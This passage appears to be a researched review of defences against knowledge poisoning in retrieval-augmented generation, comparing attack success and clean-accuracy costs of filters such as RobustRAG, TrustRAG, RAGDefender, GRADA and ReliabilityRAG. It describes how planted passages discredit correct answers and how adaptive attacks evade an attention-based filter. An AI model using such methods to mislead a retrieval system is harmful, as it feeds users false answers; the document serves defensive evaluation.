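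Using stronger models reduced DenialRAG's success more than CorruptRAG's. DenialRAG's average ASR fell from 84% on the four cheaper models to 53% on the four frontier ones, while CorruptRAG's fell from 77% to 65%. With GPT-5.5, CorruptRAG still succeeded on 76% of Natural Questions queries and 91% of HotpotQA questions. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that a model can check from memory whether an answer was right when it was trained, but can't easily tell whether the answer has changed since. If so, a defence that relies on the model's memory will have the same weakness.

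They tested five defences with six of the models. These are the average attack success rates across the six models and three datasets:

| Defence | PoisonedRAG, one passage | CorruptRAG | DenialRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 74% | 76% |
| Paraphrased question | 49% | 71% | 67% |
| TrustRAG | 50% | 61% | 44% |
| Astute RAG | 31% | 39% | 47% |
| InstructRAG | 30% | 42% | 47% |
| RobustRAG | 19% | 20% | 18% |

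RobustRAG did badly when most passages were planted, but it gives the best protection against a single planted passage. It processes each passage separately, so a planted one can't discredit the others. This would explain why its ASR is nearly the same for all three attacks, although two of them are much stronger without a defence. It does worst on HotpotQA, where ASR averaged about 30% for each attack, compared with 10% to 15% on the other datasets. This is probably because few benign passages can answer a multi-hop question alone.

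TrustRAG hardly reduced the success of a single PoisonedRAG passage in the DenialRAG tests, although its developers had reported a large reduction. With Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, the attack's success rate fell from 73% to 9% in the developers' test (Zhou and colleagues) but only from 56% to 47% in the DenialRAG test (Zhurekbay and colleagues). TrustRAG's second stage gave most of the protection in the developers' test but seems to have done little in the DenialRAG tests, and Zhurekbay and colleagues don't explain why. Scoring may account for part of the gap, because they counted an attack as successful if the response contained the attacker's answer, even if the response went on to reject it. They also report no accuracy figures for the defences.

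Neither paper tested its attack against RAGDefender, SeCon-RAG, GRADA, ReliabilityRAG or MIRAGE. GRADA's developers planted one passage per question, but those passages were not written to discredit the correct answer. CorruptRAG and DenialRAG passages both refer to the correct answer, so they may share more words with golden passages than ordinary planted passages do. This could raise their scores in the versions of GRADA that measure word overlap. ReliabilityRAG should be less affected because it compares answers, not passages.

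### Looking at influence instead of resemblance

A lone passage that changes the answer has to affect the model more than the benign passages do, whether or not it resembles them. *Through the Stealth Lens* bases a defence on this idea. It assumes that the attacker planted fewer than half of the passages and that the benign ones agree on the correct answer, with at least two supporting it. If the model still gives the attacker's answer, a minority of the passages must have outweighed the rest, and this imbalance should leave a trace inside the model.

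The paper defines stealth with a game. A referee takes one question and prepares two retrieved sets, one clean and one with planted passages, then gives both to a defender in random order. The defender has to pick the poisoned set. The defender's advantage is

advantage = |P(correct pick) − ½|

An attack is perfectly stealthy if no efficient defender can do better than guessing, which means an advantage of zero.

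To play this game, the researchers score each passage by the attention it receives. Let A[i, j] be the attention from the i-th piece of the answer to the j-th piece of the prompt, averaged over the model's layers and attention heads. The score of a passage z is

score(z) = sum of A[i, j] over all pieces i of the answer and the α most-attended pieces j of z

Using only the top 5 or 10 pieces stops long passages from scoring highly just because of their length, though the researchers also tried using all of them. They divide each passage's score by the total for the retrieved set to get its share of the attention. If one passage dominates, the variance of these shares is high.

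The researchers' defender picks the set with the higher variance. On attacks that had succeeded against an undefended system, it was right 78% of the time on average, an advantage of .28. Its accuracy ranged from 41% to 99% depending on the model, dataset, attack and α. The game is easier than filtering, because a real filter has no clean set for the same question to compare with.

The filter therefore needs a fixed threshold. It works as follows:

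1. Sort the passages by attention, to reduce the advantage of appearing near the end of the prompt.
2. Compute the shares and their variance.
3. Stop if the variance is at or below the threshold.
4. Otherwise, remove the passage with the largest share and return to step 2, unless the filter has already removed as many passages as the attacker could have planted.

The researchers set the variance threshold at 26.2, using clean retrieved sets from one dataset and one model. If nine of ten passages get equal shares of the attention, the variance exceeds the threshold when the tenth gets more than about 25%, compared with 10% under an even split. The filter can then remove that passage even if it resembles none of the others.

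### Results and adaptive attacks

The main experiments used 100 questions per dataset, with one planted passage among ten. These are the results for a PoisonedRAG passage on RealtimeQA, a dataset of questions about recent news, with ASR first and accuracy second. The attention filter used all the pieces of each passage, and the RobustRAG version was the one that combines keywords from separate answers.

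| Answering model | No defence | RobustRAG | Attention filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 23% / 50% | 6% / 55% | 9% / 57% |
| Llama 2 7B | 17% / 57% | 5% / 53% | 7% / 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29% / 21% | 6% / 57% | 6% / 57% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 17% / 46% | 3% / 37% | 9% / 53% |
| GPT-4o | 27% / 56% | 4% / 63% | 9% / 61% |

The attention filter stops most of the attacks, but slightly fewer overall than RobustRAG. Unlike RobustRAG, it lets the model process the remaining passages together, which improves accuracy with some models and matters most for multi-hop questions. On HotpotQA, the filter had a lower ASR than RobustRAG in all six comparisons. Combining the two defences gave a lower ASR and higher accuracy than RobustRAG alone in all 18 comparisons.

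An operator can't see the attention inside a closed model such as GPT-4o, so the researchers measured it in Mistral 7B. The filter still worked, which suggests that different models tend to focus on the same passages.

These tests favor the filter because the researchers set its assumed corruption rate to 10%, the actual share of passages the attacker planted. A real operator has to guess this rate. At 10%, the filter could remove at most one passage. Even without a defense, the attack was fairly weak, especially on Natural Questions, where a single PoisonedRAG passage succeeded only 5% to 11% of the time. Most of those retrieved sets came from Google Search, which may have supplied several passages with the correct answer.

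The researchers acknowledge that when only one benign passage has the correct answer, that passage may attract the most attention, and the filter may remove it. The exchange-of-authors argument therefore still applies to filtering by influence. This method assumes that more than one benign passage has the correct answer, instead of assuming that planted passages resemble each other.

The researchers designed stealthier attacks to draw less attention while still producing the false answer. In tests on 20 questions per dataset, these succeeded up to 35% of the time, less often than against an undefended system. *Through the Stealth Lens* treats them as an extreme case, because the attacker needs the exact benign passages, access to the model's internals and up to 10,000 seconds (nearly three hours) of computation per question. The computation seems a weak barrier to someone who cares about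 one particular answer. The required access is a better obstacle, but a public corpus and an open model would provide much of it.

### Stopping passages from affecting each other

Dekel and colleagues keep every passage and change how the model reads them. Normally, the model processes each piece of text using everything before it, so its internal representation of one passage depends on earlier passages. Their method, sparse document attention, blocks this. A piece of text at position r can use a piece at position c only if c is not later than r and at least one of these is true:

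- c is in the instructions at the start of the prompt.
- r is in the question or the answer.
- r and c are in the same passage.

Unlike RobustRAG, which answers from each passage separately, this change still lets the model combine passages when it reads the question and writes the answer. It needs no retraining, but it works only with open models because it requires control over the model's attention.

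With the same Llama model and one planted passage, Dekel and colleagues got these results, again with ASR first and accuracy second:

| Dataset | Passages retrieved | No defence | Sparse attention | Sparse attention with RAGDefender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 5 | 68% / 15% | 41% / 23% | 50% / 15% |
| HotpotQA | 10 | 66% / 18% | 28% / 26% | 14% / 19% |
| TriviaQA | 5 | 47% / 54% | 20% / 69% | 25% / 59% |
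| TriviaQA | 10 | 41% / 57% | 11% / 74% | 11% / 69% |
| Natural Questions | 5 | 41% / 33% | 17% / 37% | 17% / 31% |
| Natural Questions | 10 | 36% / 35% | 10% / 37% | 6% / 31% |

Sparse attention reduced ASR substantially in every case. In a much larger Llama model with 70 billion parameters, it cut ASR with ten passages from 52% to 19% on HotpotQA and from 29% to 7% on Natural Questions. Accuracy improved less than ASR, because the model sometimes replaced the attacker's answer with a different wrong one. Without an attack, sparse attention lowered accuracy until the researchers briefly fine-tuned the model to work with it.

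Dekel and colleagues argue that ordinary attention lets a planted passage corrupt the model's representations of the benign ones. In their test, those representations were less likely to produce the correct answer under ordinary attention. But such corruption can't explain the results in the table, because the planted passage came last and a passage can affect only the text after it. Sparse attention must have helped there by preventing the planted passage from drawing on the benign ones. Results were similar when the planted passage came first or in a random position, so both effects may matter.

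Adding RAGDefender to sparse attention lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points in every row, and with one planted passage among five, it never lowered ASR. With two planted among five on HotpotQA, however, it reduced ASR from 63% to 28%. Whether an operator should add RAGDefender therefore depends on how many passages the attacker planted, which the operator doesn't know.

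## What pairwise filters remove and cost when nothing is poisoned

For most questions that users ask a real system, nobody has planted poisoned passages. A filter like RAGDefender still runs on those questions, and every passage it removes is benign.

### RAGDefender on clean sets

Kim and colleagues report that filtering does little harm when nothing is poisoned. On Natural Questions, it lowered Gemini's accuracy by 2% and had no measurable effect on the other models. They also report that RAGDefender "correctly identifies the golden passage among legitimate passages" 97% of the time, which presumably means that the filter kept it. The two results are consistent, because losing the only golden passage on 3% of questions should lower accuracy by about three points at most.

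The single-hop formulas remove at least one passage from every set, but most of what they could remove here was useless, because each set had one golden passage and four on loosely related subjects. When N_adv is 1 or 2, Stage 2 uses only the most similar pair, so the golden passage is kept if both passages in that pair come from the other four. A random pair would include the golden passage 40% of the time. Given the result, the golden passage must have been less similar to the other four than they were to each other in most of these sets.

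A good retriever often returns several passages that answer the question. Suppose three of five passages name Paris as the capital of France in similar words, and two describe Versailles. Clustering separates the three from the two. If only the Paris passages are full of keywords, RAGDefender sets N_adv, its estimate of the number of poisoned passages, to 3. The three most similar pairs are all pairs of Paris passages, so RAGDefender removes all three passages that contain the answer and keeps the two about Versailles. The answer would have had a better chance of surviving if the retriever had returned only one Paris passage.

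Kim and colleagues report no result for HotpotQA without poisoned passages. Their clean sets for that dataset contained only two golden passages each, and the printed formula never removes anything from such sets, so a test on them would show no loss. The closest evidence from another study is a loss of about five points, which Dekel and colleagues measured with one planted passage among five.

### TrustRAG on facts the model cannot know

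Jung and colleagues tested TrustRAG on NeoQA, a set of questions about fictional news events. Its creators release the text in encrypted form to keep it out of training data, so a model can answer only from the retrieved articles. The corpus has 1,440 articles from 12 fictional timelines. Jung and colleagues used the 1,157 questions for which the benchmark supplies sufficient evidence, retrieved five articles for each, and had Llama 3.1 8B answer. They ran the same comparison on 1,000 HotpotQA questions. Nothing was poisoned in either test:

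| Dataset | Condition | Passages removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeoQA | No filter | 0% | 29.13% |
| NeoQA | TrustRAG | 91.48% | 5.79% |
| NeoQA | No retrieval | – | 3.28% |
| HotpotQA | No filter | 0% | 49.10% |
| HotpotQA | TrustRAG | 12.78% | 43.70% |
| HotpotQA | No retrieval | – | 37.20% |

On NeoQA, TrustRAG removed more than four in five articles. Retrieval without the filter raised accuracy by about 26 points over no retrieval, but with TrustRAG the gain was only 2.5 points.

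TrustRAG's similarity threshold was not the main cause of its low clean accuracy. Jung and colleagues tried ten values from .10 to .99, and clean accuracy stayed between 4.32% and 12.62%. Accuracy was highest at .99, where the filter still removed 64% of the articles. Raising the threshold from .70 to .99 also weakened the protection, increasing the success rate of the CamoDocs attack from 9% to 25%.

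A similarity threshold of .99 should remove only near-copies, so it is odd that it still removes so much. Either the encoder gives many NeoQA articles nearly identical embeddings, or another part of TrustRAG, such as its wording check, removes passages that the similarity threshold would keep. The sweep doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

NeoQA may also be an unusually hard case. A language model generated the events, and presumably the articles too, so the benign text may have the uniform style that TrustRAG treats as a sign of poisoning. News written by people could be more varied, but an operator whose corpus contains a lot of machine-written text would face the same difficulty.

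### Why older question sets hide the loss

Llama 3.1 8B answered 37% of the HotpotQA questions correctly from memory. A filter that deleted every passage would therefore lower accuracy by only 12 points, and an operator might conclude that it does little harm. The same filter would eliminate nearly all correct answers on NeoQA. Memory may also partly explain why RAGDefender loses little accuracy on Natural Questions when nothing is poisoned.

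Memory isn't the whole explanation, because TrustRAG also removed far fewer passages on HotpotQA, whose corpus has more than five million texts on many subjects. NeoQA has about 120 articles per timeline, so the top five articles for a question probably cover the same story. A company's document store may be closer to NeoQA in this respect.

On HotpotQA, TrustRAG lost 5.4 of the 11.9 points that retrieval had added, nearly half, while removing only an eighth of the passages. The simple query detector that Jung and colleagues tested lowered the same model's score by 0.3 points on HotpotQA, although it was about as good as TrustRAG at stopping ordinary PoisonedRAG passages.

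### GRADA without an attack

Zheng and colleagues measured clean accuracy by exact match, which counts an answer only if it is identical to the reference answer. Each cell gives the result for GPT-3.5 Turbo and then Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 16% / 4% | 24% / 3% | 12% / 4% |
| No filter | 64% / 57% | 59% / 50% | 76% / 55% |
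| GRADA, embeddings | 64% / 52% | 61% / 55% | 74% / 58% |
| GRADA, word overlap | 57% / 47% | 65% / 53% | 75% / 54% |
| GRADA, word overlap with question penalty | 50% / 43% | 62% / 55% | 75% / 57% |
| BGE, an ordinary reranker | 68% / 58% | 65% / 54% | 78% / 59% |
| RobustRAG | 68% / 34% | 48% / 39% | 59% / 36% |

On the two single-hop datasets, GRADA does almost no harm to answers and sometimes improves them. Some of the gain probably comes from choosing five passages out of ten, while the unfiltered system takes the retriever's first five. The BGE reranker also chooses from ten, so it is a fairer comparison, and in most cases it does as well as GRADA or slightly better.

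On HotpotQA, by contrast, the version with the question penalty, which gave the best protection there, lowered accuracy by 14 points with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 13 with Llama. The two golden passages for a multi-hop question often have little in common, so neither gives the other much support in the graph. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off, though they also write that GRADA defends without compromising overall performance.

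In the no-retrieval row, Llama 3.1 8B scores 4% on HotpotQA by exact match. It scored 37% in the tests by Jung and colleagues, who had a language model judge the answers. The questions and prompts also differed, but the scoring rule must account for part of the gap, because exact match rejects correct answers that are worded differently.

### ReliabilityRAG without an attack

Shen and colleagues found almost no loss on clean data. These are the scores without a filter and with ReliabilityRAG. The first two datasets show accuracy, and the last is a score out of 100 that GPT-4o gave to biographies written by the system:

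| Answering model | Passages | RealtimeQA | Natural Questions | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 10 | 64 → 70 | 56.2 → 60 | 72.9 → 73.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10 | 64 → 70 | 58.4 → 60.2 | 72.6 → 73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 10 | 77 → 76 | 66.6 → 66 | 81 → 80.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 50 | 67 → 72 | 60.8 → 62.8 | 69 → 70.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50 | 62 → 71 | 55 → 58 | 67.9 → 72 |
| GPT-4o mini | 50 | 71 → 77 | 65.4 → 68.6 | 81.2 → 81.3 |

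The largest loss is one point, and several results improve by five or more. In the same tests with ten passages, RobustRAG lost 6 to 10 points on Natural Questions and 14 to 20 on the biographies.

The improvements may not come from the contradiction graph, because the filter first drops irrelevant passages, which could help by itself. With fifty passages, the sampling also favours the top of the list, with about two-thirds of draws coming from the first ten.

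None of these datasets was designed to require multi-hop reasoning, which is where GRADA did worst. ReliabilityRAG could have a similar problem, because it has the model answer from each passage alone.

### How common attacks would have to be

A filter that loses accuracy on clean questions can still be worthwhile if it gains enough on attacked ones. If it loses L points on clean questions and gains G points on attacked ones, it breaks even when the share of attacked questions is

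p = L / (L + G)

On HotpotQA with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GRADA with the question penalty lowers accuracy by 14.3 points when nothing is poisoned (L). Under a PoisonedRAG attack with one planted passage, it raises accuracy from 32.3% to 51.0%, a gain of 18.7 points (G). The break-even share of attacked questions is therefore 14.3 / (14.3 + 18.7), or 43%, which hardly any real system reaches.

This calculation counts all wrong answers equally, but an operator may consider the attacker's answer much worse than an ordinary mistake. If it is ten times as bad, the break-even share falls to about 3%, assuming every response is either correct, the attacker's answer or some other error. That is still a lot for a general search tool, but perhaps not for a system that answers questions about one contested product or election. On Natural Questions there is no such trade-off, because the same version of GRADA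 raised accuracy with and without the attack.

### Honest passages that resemble each other

Many ordinary corpora contain groups of passages that a resemblance filter could mistake for planted ones:

- News sites publish the same agency report with a new headline and small edits.
- Other websites copy encyclopaedia articles, sometimes without later corrections.
- Contracts, product pages and medical leaflets repeat the same standard paragraphs and differ in a few details.
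- Document stores keep successive versions of one policy or manual.

Standard paragraphs are especially problematic because the part that differs between them is often the answer. Suppose a user asks for one laptop's battery capacity, and the retriever returns five models' data sheets, which are nearly identical apart from the numbers. If all five contain at least three of the top five keywords, RAGDefender sets N_adv to 3 or 4 and keeps only one or two sheets. If the right sheet is no more distinctive than the others, RAGDefender keeps it 20% to 40% of the time, well below the 97% that Kim and colleagues report. TrustRAG might remove all five and leave the language model to answer from memory, which is unlikely to include a recent laptop's specifications.

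The share of near-duplicates in the whole corpus can understate this risk. If a corpus holds 1,000 different articles, ten of them in five copies each and the rest only once, fewer than 5% of its documents have copies. But a question about one of those ten articles could fill all five places in the retrieved set with copies, and people probably ask most about widely copied stories. An operator would learn more by running the filter on a sample of real questions and checking how often it removes a passage that contains the answer.

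### Honest sources that are outdated or disagree

Filters that favour agreement handle copies better, as long as the copies are right. They have trouble when the facts change. The day after a company appoints a new chief executive, one retrieved article might name the new executive and four older articles the previous one. ReliabilityRAG would find that the new article contradicts each of the older four, and it would keep the older four. Ranking the new article first wouldn't help, because rank only breaks ties. GRADA would probably also favour the older articles if they resemble each other.

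The new article resembles a CorruptRAG passage, which leads the model to treat the correct answer as outdated. A filter that stops this attack by counting the passages that support each answer will also suppress a true correction until enough other sources repeat it. Dates could help separate the two, but only if the attacker can't forge them.

Successive versions of a document cause trouble for both kinds of filter. If four old versions of a staff handbook allow 25 days of leave and the current one allows 30, an agreement filter keeps the old rule. A resemblance filter removes most of the versions, regardless of which one is in force.

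Some questions have no settled answer. Geographers disagree about whether the Nile or the Amazon is longer, partly because they measure from different starting points. If three retrieved passages favour the Nile and two favour the Amazon, ReliabilityRAG keeps only the three that favour the Nile. The model then answers "the Nile" without mentioning the dispute, though it might have explained both positions if it had seen all five passages. An accuracy score would not reveal this loss if the benchmark accepts only one river as correct.

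### Running time and price

In tests by Kim and colleagues, RAGDefender ran without a graphics processor (GPU) and took an average of 0.774 seconds per question, compared with 9.552 for RobustRAG and 1.187 for Discern-and-Answer. These timings come from Natural Questions sets in which half of the passages were planted, but a clean set of the same size should take about as long.

The gap in running time between RAGDefender and RobustRAG depends on the answering model. RobustRAG took 2.3 seconds with Gemini and 23.4 with the larger LLaMA-2 model, while RAGDefender took between 0.76 and 0.78 with every model. RAGDefender's time probably varies so little because it excludes the answering model, which still has to run once after the filter. RobustRAG's time includes producing the answers, so the difference for a user is less than twelvefold.

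The memory comparison has a similar problem. Kim and colleagues list 15 to 34 gigabytes of GPU memory for RobustRAG and none for RAGDefender. Most of that memory presumably holds the answering model, so an operator who runs the model locally would need that memory with either defence.

Their prices are harder to use. They report less than one cent for RAGDefender and an average of $17.85 for RobustRAG, rising to $59 with GPT-4o, and say the API prices cover 100 inferences. For the smaller LLaMA-2 model, they counted only the GPU's electricity but still reported $1.56. That would buy about 10 kilowatt-hours at 15 cents each, but 100 questions at 10.8 seconds each take 18 minutes, in which one GPU uses about a tenth of a kilowatt-hour. The totals probably cover many more than 100 questions, so the ratio between the two defences is more informative than the dollar amounts.

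GRADA can be faster still. Zheng and colleagues measured 0.02 seconds per question for the version based on word overlap, 0.05 with the question penalty and 0.62 with embeddings, compared with 11.59 for RobustRAG. Computing embeddings therefore seems to be the slow part of a similarity filter, and an operator could avoid most of that work by storing the passages' embeddings in advance.

Comparing more passages adds little to the cost when each comparison is a cosine similarity, which takes only a few hundred or thousand multiplications. ReliabilityRAG's contradiction graph is much more expensive, because it needs a run of the NLI model for every pair as well as the language model calls:

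| Retrieved passages | Pairs to judge | Language model calls | Subsets to search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 6 | 32 |
| 10 | 45 | 11 | 1,024 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 51 | about 10¹⁵ |
| 50, in 20 samples | 190 | 21 | about 1 million |

If each NLI judgement took a hundredth of a second and ran one after another, ten passages would need about half a second and fifty about 12 seconds. Running them in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the computation. Searching the subsets of passages is a harder limit. A computer that checked a billion subsets per second would need 13 days to check every subset of fifty passages, which is why Shen and colleagues switch to samples for large sets.

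The filters do this extra computation for every question, attacked or not. At a million questions a day, RAGDefender would keep about nine machines like the one in its tests busy around the clock. ReliabilityRAG with ten passages would raise daily language model calls from one million to 11 million.

### Use in real systems

Kim and colleagues say that operators can readily add RAGDefender to open-source retrieval systems and to company systems whose pipeline they control. Commercial products such as Windows Copilot don't accept custom filters, so their users would have to wait for the vendor to add one. The paper doesn't describe an operator who has deployed RAGDefender. A public PyPI package makes the filter easy to install, but that doesn't show that anyone relies on it.

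All the accuracy and running-time measurements above come from benchmark questions. They don't show how often these filters would remove useful passages in a live service where the corpus changes daily and users ask both single-hop and multi-hop questions without labelling them.
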